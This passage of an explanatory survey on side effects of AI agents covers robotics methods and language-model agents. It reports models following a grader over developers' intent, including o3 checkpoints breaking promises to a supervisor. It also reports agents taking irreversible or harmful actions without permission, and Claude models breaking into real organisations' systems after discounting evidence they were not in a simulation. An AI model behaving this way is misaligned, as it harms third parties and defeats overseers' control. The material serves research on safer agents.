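A car that learns penalties from its speed alone has a milder problem, because driving slowly does prevent splashes. Suppose its route has 20 cells, 2 of them with puddles, and it has enough slack to slow down in two cells. It gives every fast move the same penalty, so it has no reason to slow down at the puddles rather than elsewhere. If it picks two cells at random, it will prevent a tenth of the splashes on average. It would have to drive slowly the whole way to be sure of preventing them all.

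Saisubramanian and colleagues simulated both cases, training the robot with pushing as its only feature and the car with speed as its only feature. Both agents became worse at avoiding harm. They still had the features they needed for their tasks, since pushing a box doesn't require information about what the floor is made of. An engineer who keeps the state as small as the task allows would leave out the features that were missing here.

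### Finding blind spots

An agent that can't perceive what makes an action harmful may still learn where to be wary. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator that has no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car can't distinguish a street with an ambulance from one without, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. The paper calls a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state to the agent.

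Under this definition, a single complaint proves that a state is a blind spot, so approvals alone can't prove that a state is safe, however many the agent collects. If one street in fifty has an ambulance, the car has a 67% chance of collecting 20 approvals in a row without meeting one. In a blind spot, the agent asks a person what to do instead of looking for a better action, because no single action suits both situations.

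The method predicts blind spots in states nobody has labelled from the features the agent does have. An ambulance may be unusually large or brightly coloured, for example, and the car may be able to detect that. The robot whose model records only whether it is pushing has no feature that distinguishes one push from another, so after one complaint it would treat every push as a blind spot and ask for help all the way across the room.

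Some labels are also false alarms, especially those from demonstrations. The method therefore estimates how common blind spots are and how often safe and unsafe states receive each label, and uses these estimates to decide which labels to trust. It then trains a classifier, duplicating the blind-spot examples because they are rare.

One of the two tests was a version of the game FlappyBird, in which a bird flies between pipes. The agent learned to fly high, but in the "real" game it had to fly low near copper pipes, and it couldn't tell copper from steel. These are the results with a simulated expert who objected only to serious errors:

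| How the agent learned its blind spots | Average reward | Share of steps at which it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations, counting every difference as an error | −186 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, after the expert reviewed each difference | −373 | 5% |

The expert's review made the labels more accurate, yet the agent did worse than one that never asked the expert. The demonstrations showed low flight from the start, even in states where flying high was still acceptable. Once the expert had approved those states, the agent flew high without asking and reached places that no demonstration had covered.

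Asking for help does not improve the agent's representation. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) took a step towards improving it in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*. Their method uses imitation learning on demonstrations to identify features that the person uses and the agent lacks, then trains the blind-spot model. In two test domains, the agent avoided dangerous errors by transferring control to the person. A robot could discover the importance of the floor surface this way only if someone had recorded the surface along with the demonstrations.

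### When the model predicts the wrong outcome

An agent can also have a variable for an effect but predict the effect wrongly. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, discusses both problems in planning models learned from data. An engineer who writes a model and a goal together knows what the model covers, but a person who sets a goal for a learned model may not.

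In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, leaving a trail that blocks a beaver and a raccoon. If the model has no variable for oil, the user can't directly tell the planner to avoid spilling it. If the model includes oil but predicts that the truck never leaks, forbidding oil won't help either, because the planner expects no oil on any route. If the model includes oil and predicts the leak, a planner can minimise the number of goals it puts out of other agents' reach, and the truck cleans up a few cells of oil.

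Researchers wrote the oil into that model by hand. Klassen and his co-authors hope that general-purpose learned models will have large enough vocabularies to include such details. If they don't, a planner could offer the user several different plans, since she may know about the leak even if the model cannot represent it. Comparing plans takes more of her time than writing a goal.

Correcting a wrong prediction is enough when the reward is already right. Suppose a robot's reward subtracts 10 for a scratched wall, but its transition model assigns zero probability to a scratch in a narrow corridor that saves 2 steps. After three scratches in ten trips, the robot raises the probability to 0.3. The corridor now has an expected penalty of 3, so the robot goes around. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a real case in their survey. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would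 not move off the road. The cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward could startle the birds, and adding it solved the problem.

If the robot's reward gives scratches no weight, however, the same ten trips will not change its route. Better predictions still help somewhat, because a robot that expects to scratch the wall can ask about it beforehand. Conversely, a robot whose owner has told it that scratches are bad will still use the corridor if it expects no scratch there.

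### Harms that build up over many actions

Some side effects, like the track worn into a sturdy rug, build up over repeated actions. Suppose a passenger doesn't mind two splashes on a trip but assigns a penalty of 9 to three. A penalty of 3 per splash gives the right total for three splashes, but it also makes the car use up slack to avoid a single splash, which the passenger doesn't mind. To penalize three splashes but not one or two, the car needs to track how many have happened on the trip.

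Srivastava and colleagues developed controller-assisted safe planning (CASP), which learns what to keep track of. It starts with trips that someone has labelled harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful. A function supplied by the designer turns each step of a trip into a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the car was driving fast and whether there was a puddle. These facts move a finite state controller, a small memory with a fixed number of nodes, from one node to another. At the end of the trip, the controller outputs a harm category.

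Nobody specifies what the nodes stand for. The program uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating which nodes the controller passed through on the labelled trips and adjusting its transition probabilities to make the labels more likely.

For planning, CASP combines each state of the task with each node of the controller. A room with 1,000 states and a controller with 8 nodes give 8,000 combined states, and the predicted harm depends only on the current combined state and action. The planner then solves

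$$\max_\pi V^\pi(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^*(s_0)-V^\pi(s_0)\le\delta,\qquad \sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(E_t=c)\le\alpha_c .$$

The first constraint is the slack on the whole plan. In the second, $E_t$ is the harm category that the controller outputs at time $t$, and $\alpha_c$ is the user's limit for category $c$. If no plan satisfies both constraints, CASP returns no plan. A planner that ranks the task above harm would instead return the least harmful plan within the slack.

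In one test, a robot did mild harm if it dirtied a quarter of a rug or less and severe harm if it dirtied more, but it could wrap the box first at a cost of 5. After training on 75 labelled trips, an 8-node controller classified 91% of new trips correctly, compared with 67% for a 4-node controller. The robot's original policy caused harm in 97% of runs. CASP found no plan when the slack was 15% of the task's cost, but with 20% it avoided harm in every run. In a driving task where harm depended on how much of the route the car drove fast through puddles, CASP avoided all harm with a slack of 15%.

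The ranked planner that Srivastava and colleagues used for comparison caused harm in nearly every run. This is weak evidence about the value of memory, because the same planner did just as badly when single actions caused the harm and it had exact information about which ones. It used the per-action limit on slack, which was 0.05 in a test with a slack of 5, so the robot could not give up 5 at once to wrap the box.

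Srivastava (2023), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, also tested limits above zero and controllers of other sizes. A controller with 9 nodes did worse in the driving task because it overfitted the training trips. Limits above zero permit more harm than their values suggest, because the formula gives less weight to harm recorded later, and harm that depends on the whole trip is recorded only at the end. On a trip of about 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 10% permits harm on about one trip in six.

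In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) also learn from labelled trajectories, but they enforce the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty weight on violations. Their method works in both continuous and discrete domains, while CASP needs a finite set of states. CASP also depends on the facts its designer supplies. If these leave out the floor surface, the controller cannot count rug cells.

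### Harms that no robot causes alone

Several robots carrying large shelves through a narrow corridor at once can block it for human workers, even though one robot alone may bother nobody. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) divides the penalty for such joint harm among the robots. Each robot first plans its own task. A central program then calculates the joint penalty and gives each robot a share. The robots plan again, with their tasks as the first priority and avoiding their shares of the penalty as the second.

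The method, called RECON, bases the shares on how much each robot could have reduced the harm by itself. For robot $i$ in joint state $s$, it calculates

$$b_i=\tfrac12\Big(R_N^*+\epsilon+R_N(s)-\min_{s'}R_N(s')\Big),\qquad B_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R_N(s).$$

$R_N(s)$ is the joint penalty, $R_N^*$ is the largest joint penalty possible, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The states $s'$ differ from $s$ only in features that affect the harm and that robot $i$ controls, such as the size of its shelf. $B_i$ is robot $i$'s share.

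Suppose two robots carry large shelves through a corridor and a third carries a small one. The joint penalty is 10, which is also the maximum, and it would be 4 with only one large shelf. Either of the first two robots could have reduced the penalty by 6, so $b_i$ is 8 for each of them. The third could not have reduced it, but the formula still gives it a $b_i$ of 5. Their shares of the penalty are 3.8, 3.8 and 2.4. The third robot gets nearly a quarter of the blame even though it did nothing wrong, and a planner that uses slack on any predicted harm may send it on a needless detour.

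Dividing the penalty lets each robot plan separately, but it leaves out how the harm depends on the robots' combined actions. In the warehouse simulation, a robot's state included its own shelf and whether it was in a corridor, but not where the other robots were. So a robot that has learned to avoid the corridor when carrying a large shelf will avoid it even when the corridor is empty.

The method still reduced harm more than the alternatives in three simulated settings when only half the robots changed their plans. For 100 robots, the calculations took from 4 minutes in an underwater sampling task to almost three and a half hours in a kitchen. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested two physical robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable. A version of RECON that predicts penalties for new situations reduced the share of harmful states from 40% to 10%. With two rival methods, the share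 was 39% and 47%.

### Side effects on what people know

A robot can also cause trouble without damaging anything, for example by putting the dishes away in a different cupboard. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title as the term for changes in what someone knows or believes that the robot's objective doesn't specify. These include false beliefs and ignorance, but even a true belief can do harm. In one example, a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob during a pandemic that the mall is open, and he goes there and catches the disease.

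A standard reward function depends on the state of the room, which includes the dishes but not anyone's beliefs about them. The researchers add a term to the robot's reward at the end of its task:

$$\alpha_1 r+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V}\big[V(h,s)\big].$$

$V(h,s)$ is the total reward a person can expect if she has observed $h$ and the room is really in state $s$. She chooses her actions based on $h$, but their results depend on $s$, so moving the dishes can reduce her expected reward more if she didn't see it happen. The robot averages over several possible functions $V$ because it doesn't know what she wants. The weights of each part are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$.

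In a simulated kitchen, a robot took utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooked a meal and put everything away. The fastest way to finish was to put everything in the corner cupboard, but a person who then wanted the dishes would need 7 extra steps. The robot's model gave her an equal chance of wanting the dishes or the utensils, so her expected delay was 3.5 steps. Multiplied by $\alpha_2$, which was about 4, this came to about 14. Putting everything back where it came from took the robot only 4 extra steps, so it did that. In another test, the person would check only one cupboard, and a robot without the added term left her unable to finish her task. The added term also made the robot walk around a wet-floor sign instead of knocking it over.

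The last test had expired food in a cupboard. If the robot left the door open, the person would see the food, eat it and get sick, so the robot closed the door. This protected her by keeping her ignorant of the food, but she would probably have preferred a warning. The researchers point out that their method penalises false beliefs only indirectly, when they lower the person's expected reward. They also wrote the possible human policies by hand. A robot in a real kitchen would have to learn how people search for things, and people forget and draw wrong conclusions in ways that standard models of belief leave out.

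### Changing the room instead of the robot

If a robot can't represent the rug, its owner can cover the rug with a protective sheet. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping, and they cite Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. Shaping requires no change to the robot's model. It can also prevent harm the robot could not avoid, such as when carpet covers the whole floor.

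Their algorithm begins with the robot planning its task and showing the user some sample paths. From these, the user works out what the robot will do and how much harm will result. If the harm exceeds her tolerance, she picks the change $\omega$ with the highest value of

$$U(\omega)=\text{harm before}-\text{harm after}-\text{cost of }\omega,$$

assuming for now that the robot will behave as before. The robot then plans again on the updated map. If it can no longer finish its task within its slack, the user rejects the change and tries another. The process ends when the harm is tolerable, no remaining change is worth its cost, or she has tried them all. The algorithm returns the least harmful arrangement it has found.

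Suppose the rug covers 12 cells and the robot crosses 3 of them, for a penalty of 15. Removing or covering the rug avoids this penalty, but the experiments deduct 0.4 per cell for removing it, or 4.8 in total, and 0.2 per cell for covering it, or 2.4. The net gains are 10.2 and 12.6, so the user covers the rug. The robot's route stays the same, so the researchers call this a policy-preserving change. Blocking off the rug would force the robot to take the 14-step route, so it would work only with a slack of at least 4.

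In the box-pushing simulation, the user could choose among 24 changes to protect a rug and a vase. The robot's state did not include the floor surface, and the robot had no slack to take a longer route. Five or fewer sample paths were enough to find a change that prevented the harm. A shortlist of three dissimilar changes did about as well as the full list and halved the number the user had to test. An agent that learned from 500 approvals and rejections still caused harm, but the test was hard for it because it lacked the relevant feature and had no slack.

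In the driving simulation, driving fast over potholes gave passengers a bumpy ride or damaged the car. The user could fill potholes or lower speed limits, and the car could accept a 25% higher travel cost. When the user considered every available change and saw ten sample trips, shaping prevented all the harm. When the user considered a shortlist of four changes, some harm remained. Filling a pothole cost 2, and the penalty for driving fast over a shallow one was also 2, so the repair would bring no net benefit on a single trip. Spread over ten trips, the repair would cost 0.2 per trip.

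Shaping transfers much of the work from the robot to its user. She has to know what the harm is, predict the robot's behaviour from a few examples, and have the skill and authority to make the change. A passenger, for example, can't fill potholes or set speed limits. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite evidence that people are generally willing to make minor changes, but their algorithm assumes that someone has already listed the useful ones. The robot also has to plan again for each change the user tests, unless she knows its model well enough to be sure its route will stay the same.

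The method covers one robot that repeats one task. The algorithm does not check whether a permanent change would interfere with the robot's other tasks or with other robots. For example, a barrier that keeps the box off the rug could also stop the vacuum cleaner from reaching the rug.

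## Inferring unstated limits in agents built on language models

A barrier around a rug suits a robot that repeats one job, but an agent built on a language model may sort a user's email in the morning and edit her code in the afternoon. The user types a sentence telling it what to do, and it acts by calling software tools, which are functions that read, change or delete something. An earlier version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives an example of what can go wrong, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up her desktop and it deletes all the files.

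Like Alice's reward function, her sentence describes the change she wants but leaves out almost everything she would like to keep.

### From a reward function to a sentence

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer chose her reward from a set of alternatives, with certain situations in mind. The same is true of instructions. A user who wanted an empty desktop could have typed "delete everything", so the fact that she didn't is evidence. The numbers here are invented, but they show how the inference would go:

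| What the user wants | Prior | Chance she would type "clean up my desktop" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files sorted into folders | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Obvious junk removed | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Everything deleted | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

A language model's biggest advantage over the robots is its prior. Alice's robot assigned equal probability to rewards of −10 and +10 for lava. A model trained on what people write about losing their files already assigns a low probability to a user wanting everything deleted. With that prior, an agent can often avoid the worst mistakes by averaging over the possible rewards, without a special rule for the worst case. Most of the remaining doubt is between the first two rows, and the agent can handle it by moving the suspected junk into a folder where the user can still find it.

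These calculations are hard to apply to agents built on language models. To compute IRD's normalising constant, the agent would need every sentence the user might have typed and the result of acting on each one. Simulating the past requires a model of how the files came to be where they are, and the slack algorithm requires a list of every harmful action. Nobody can enumerate the states of a working computer, let alone those of the people who receive email from it. Any inference a language model makes happens inside the network, so there is no explicit posterior for a designer to inspect or a cautious planner to use.

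The representation gap is smaller for language models. A household robot may have no variable for dirt, but a language model has words for nearly anything a person might complain about. It may still fail to predict what its own tools do. If a function called "archive thread" also notifies everyone on the thread, a model that doesn't predict this will send needless notifications, even if it accurately represents how much people dislike them. More information about people's preferences would not close this prediction gap.

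### Instructions as evidence of intent

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. The new version treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, so they are strong evidence of those values but not a complete definition of them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

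*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which the Spec warns against two opposite errors. One is following instructions only literally, which fails in the cases users didn't anticipate, where they most need the model's abilities. The other is made by a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces the user's judgement with its own. If a user asks an agent to send an angry email, for example, the agent can point out that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of her regret as her decision not to send it.

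Under OpenAI's Model Spec, preferences that a model infers from context never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), so the model can use them only where the instructions leave room. IRD has no such restriction. If the posterior favours a heavy lava penalty, Alice's robot goes around the lava whatever weight she wrote. The Spec's rule is easier to apply to sentences than to reward functions, because a feature has a weight of zero whether the designer forgot it or deliberately ignored it. A user can make that difference explicit by writing "don't worry about the old folder" instead of leaving the folder unmentioned.

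KIberblick also describes the Spec's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. Asking makes sense because a payment is hard to reverse and the user may not have had new bank details in mind when she gave her standing instruction. The Spec also discourages the model from storing a request made in one context as a lasting preference, unless the user says it is one. A learned penalty function, by contrast, applies a single complaint about one rug cell to every similar cell.

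OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec's guidance on controlling side effects. The model should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the objective and reduce bad surprises, while completing the task quickly and effectively. This guidance resembles a slack with no set value, because the model has to judge how much delay a given precaution is worth. In the October version, users can waive the guidance with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he mentions an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. The person who waives the guidance may not be the one who suffers the harm, which is also the problem with letting a passenger choose the slack for a car that splashes pedestrians.

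The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they don't yet fully do so. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

### When the model follows its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues their intentions behaves like one that pursues high scores. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

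Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used training to instil these beliefs because a model might disbelieve such a claim in its instructions, or recognise it as a test.

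The models were checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the grader's style preferences, such as whether to use double quotes, conflicted with those of users or developers. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more often.

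The late checkpoint had learned from the documents what OpenAI's leadership wanted, but it did what it believed the grader would reward, even when its reasoning acknowledged the conflict. So a model can know a great deal about what people object to without acting on it. If a grader checks only whether code passes its tests, a model that follows the grader has no incentive to preserve a file the tests don't use.

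These results come from intermediate checkpoints and concern promises and coding style, so they are only indirect evidence about side effects. Both sets of documents also made the earlier checkpoint break far fewer promises than before, and the researchers suspect that reading about honesty made honesty more salient. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone, and it grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

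### Reward models that represent their own uncertainty

The grader is often a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to give each output a score $r$. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer output $A$ to output $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A single score from a reward model doesn't show whether people find an action mediocre or have never compared anything like it. One remedy is to train several reward models, from different random starting points or on different samples of the data, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty.

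Suppose an agent can free disk space by deleting a folder of old logs or by compressing it. Five reward models score deletion at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −6, and all score compression at 1. Deletion has the higher mean, 1.2, but its scores have a standard deviation of 3.6. If the agent subtracts half the standard deviation from each mean, as Alice's robot could, deletion falls to −0.6 and compression stays at 1, so the agent compresses the folder. It would also choose compression if it compared each option's lowest score.

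A single network can also learn to output a range of scores, but the range can be wide either because users disagree or because the network was trained on too few relevant comparisons. If half of all users want to keep old logs, the range will stay wide however many comparisons the network learns from, so the agent should ask this particular user. If nobody has judged the deletion of a log folder, more comparisons would narrow the range.

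The networks can also make the same mistake, since they often start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons. If the people who made those comparisons saw only a message that the disk now had more space, all five networks might score deletion at 3, and their agreement would look like certainty. IRD remained uncertain about lava because it kept every reward in its prior that fitted the evidence. Five networks represent only five possible rewards, and nothing forces them to differ about what the evidence leaves open.

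Liu and colleagues' worst-case planner avoids relying on a few networks, but it can't distinguish a harmless novelty from a dangerous one. A more cautious reward model also doesn't solve the problem that Højmark and colleagues describe, because a model that pursues the grader's approval would avoid a side effect only if it predicted that the grader would detect it.

### Learning from what earlier actions broke

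An agent can also learn from the consequences of its own actions. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, favours arise when one agent needs a change to a file that another agent owns. In the paper's trap tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's code, but a safe alternative always exists.

The researchers tried a penalty for harmful favours and two types of error report. Raw reports listed all the files that the agents had edited in the last round if anything had broken. Causal reports identified the exact code responsible. Each condition covered 200 trap tasks, so the published percentages correspond to these counts:

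| Condition | Favours | Safe | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 155 | 87 | 68 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 107 | 34 | 24.1% |
| Raw reports | 165 | 123 | 42 | 25.5% |
| Causal reports | 174 | 138 | 36 | 20.7% |

The penalty led to slightly fewer harmful favours than causal reports did, but also to 31 fewer safe ones. It reduced the success rate of the agents that needed changes from 77.5% to 70.5%, while causal reports raised it to 83.5%. The difference between raw and causal reports is about 5 percentage points, with a similar standard error, so it may be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports telling agents what broke, but doesn't show that they also need to know which line of code broke it.

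A penalty gives an agent a reason to avoid harm, but the simplest way to do that is to stop helping. An error report gives the agent a prediction it lacked, that a change like this one breaks someone else's code. The agents kept a history of earlier tasks, so they could use the reports without retraining or a separate penalty function.

They could also learn from very few examples. Each run in the main experiment began with two practice tasks, during which a reviewer approved only changes that did no harm. When the practice tasks were traps, later favours on trap tasks were harmful less often than when the practice tasks were safe:

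| Model | Harmful favours after safe practice | Harmful favours after trap practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The simulated box-pushing robot needed hundreds of answers to learn about two features. Training had presumably already taught the language models that changing a shared setting can break other people's programs, and two practice tasks were enough to make three of them more careful. Claude often found the safe alternative without the practice tasks. The other three were probably trained on similar text, so the models may differ less in what they have learned than in whether they use it.

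The researchers also tested a strict limit by telling agents to edit only the files that their own tasks required. The agents did no favours and so caused no harm, but none of the agents that needed a change completed its task. Zhang and colleagues' agent also starts by treating everything unknown as forbidden, but it can ask the user for permission.

The error reports depend on the absent team having written tests for the things it cares about. An agent that deletes someone's only copy of a photograph may not trigger any test. The experiments with penalties and reports also used only one model, GPT-6-Luna, in small artificial repositories.

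### Training on good and bad examples

*Small agents should know what their tools do* compares showing a model what to do with showing it what not to do. The researchers built a simulated office with 18 tools for email, contacts, a calendar and a task list. They labelled each tool by its effect: computing something, reading data, making a change that the user can correct later, or doing something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it. An agent has to ask before any irreversible action, avoid repeating actions such as sending or paying, and read data before changing it.

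Before training, the small open model Qwen3-4B took 94 irreversible actions without permission in 498 tasks. It asked for permission before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending anything, and in 10% of tasks it changed something unrelated to the request. Training on correct examples raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar types of task. On a harder set with new types of task and distracting tools, violations fell from 0.15 to 0.003 per task.

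The researchers then added 7,580 pairs of examples. Each pair had the same conversation up to some point, followed by a good next step and a bad one, such as deleting a meeting without asking. One of the three training methods they tried makes the words of the bad step less likely by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{t\in S^-}\log\big(1-p(y_t^-)\big),$$

where $S^-$ is the part of the bad step that differs from the good one, and $p(y_t^-)$ is the probability the model gives to each word or part of a word in it. For comparison, a control model trained for the same number of extra steps on good examples alone. None of the three methods beat the control on any of the held-out tests.

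This seems to conflict with Poole and Lee's finding that criticism helps, but their agent was imitating a mixture of good and poor demonstrations, so the agent could use criticism to learn which parts not to copy. The office model had learned only from correct examples, and it had almost stopped making mistakes in the office by the time it saw the bad ones. Specific good examples could still change its behaviour, but only narrowly. Examples of declining a request because the necessary tool was missing did not teach the model to decline off-topic requests.

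Training on office tasks raised the model's success rate in an online shop whose tools it had never seen from 74% to 83%, but it also made the model ask much less often before taking irreversible actions there. During training, the researchers had shown the model the tools' names, descriptions and parameters but not their effect labels, so it had learned to ask before using tools with certain names, much as a robot that can't perceive rugs might memorise their coordinates. Adding the labels to the descriptions and renaming some of the office tools during training helped only a little.

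The model also failed to learn to resolve ambiguous names. When a first name in a request could refer to more than one contact, none of the versions trained on bad examples learned to ask which person the user meant.

### Side effects in other tests and in real systems

*Small agents should know what their tools do* also cites measurements by other researchers. In ClawsBench, where agents work with mock email, calendars and documents, they took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs. Another study tested agents that didn't yet know whether their first attempt had worked, or that received the same request twice. Leading models repeated the action in 56% to 74% of these cases, which in practice could mean paying a bill twice. Attaching an identifier to each request, so that the receiving system can recognise duplicates, reduced repeated actions from 28% to 4%, but it doesn't teach the agent to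 avoid the mistake.

Agents may also have evidence of an effect and discount it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' behaviour in such incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

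The false description resembles the incorrect record that led Alice's robot to believe she had tested it on lava. The October Model Spec addresses this kind of error by instructing OpenAI's models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task appears to be a simulation. This worst-case rule restricts the agent little when it can do the task without touching anything that might belong to someone else.

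A model that learns from reports of damage can learn only after someone notices it. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and did not find it until August.
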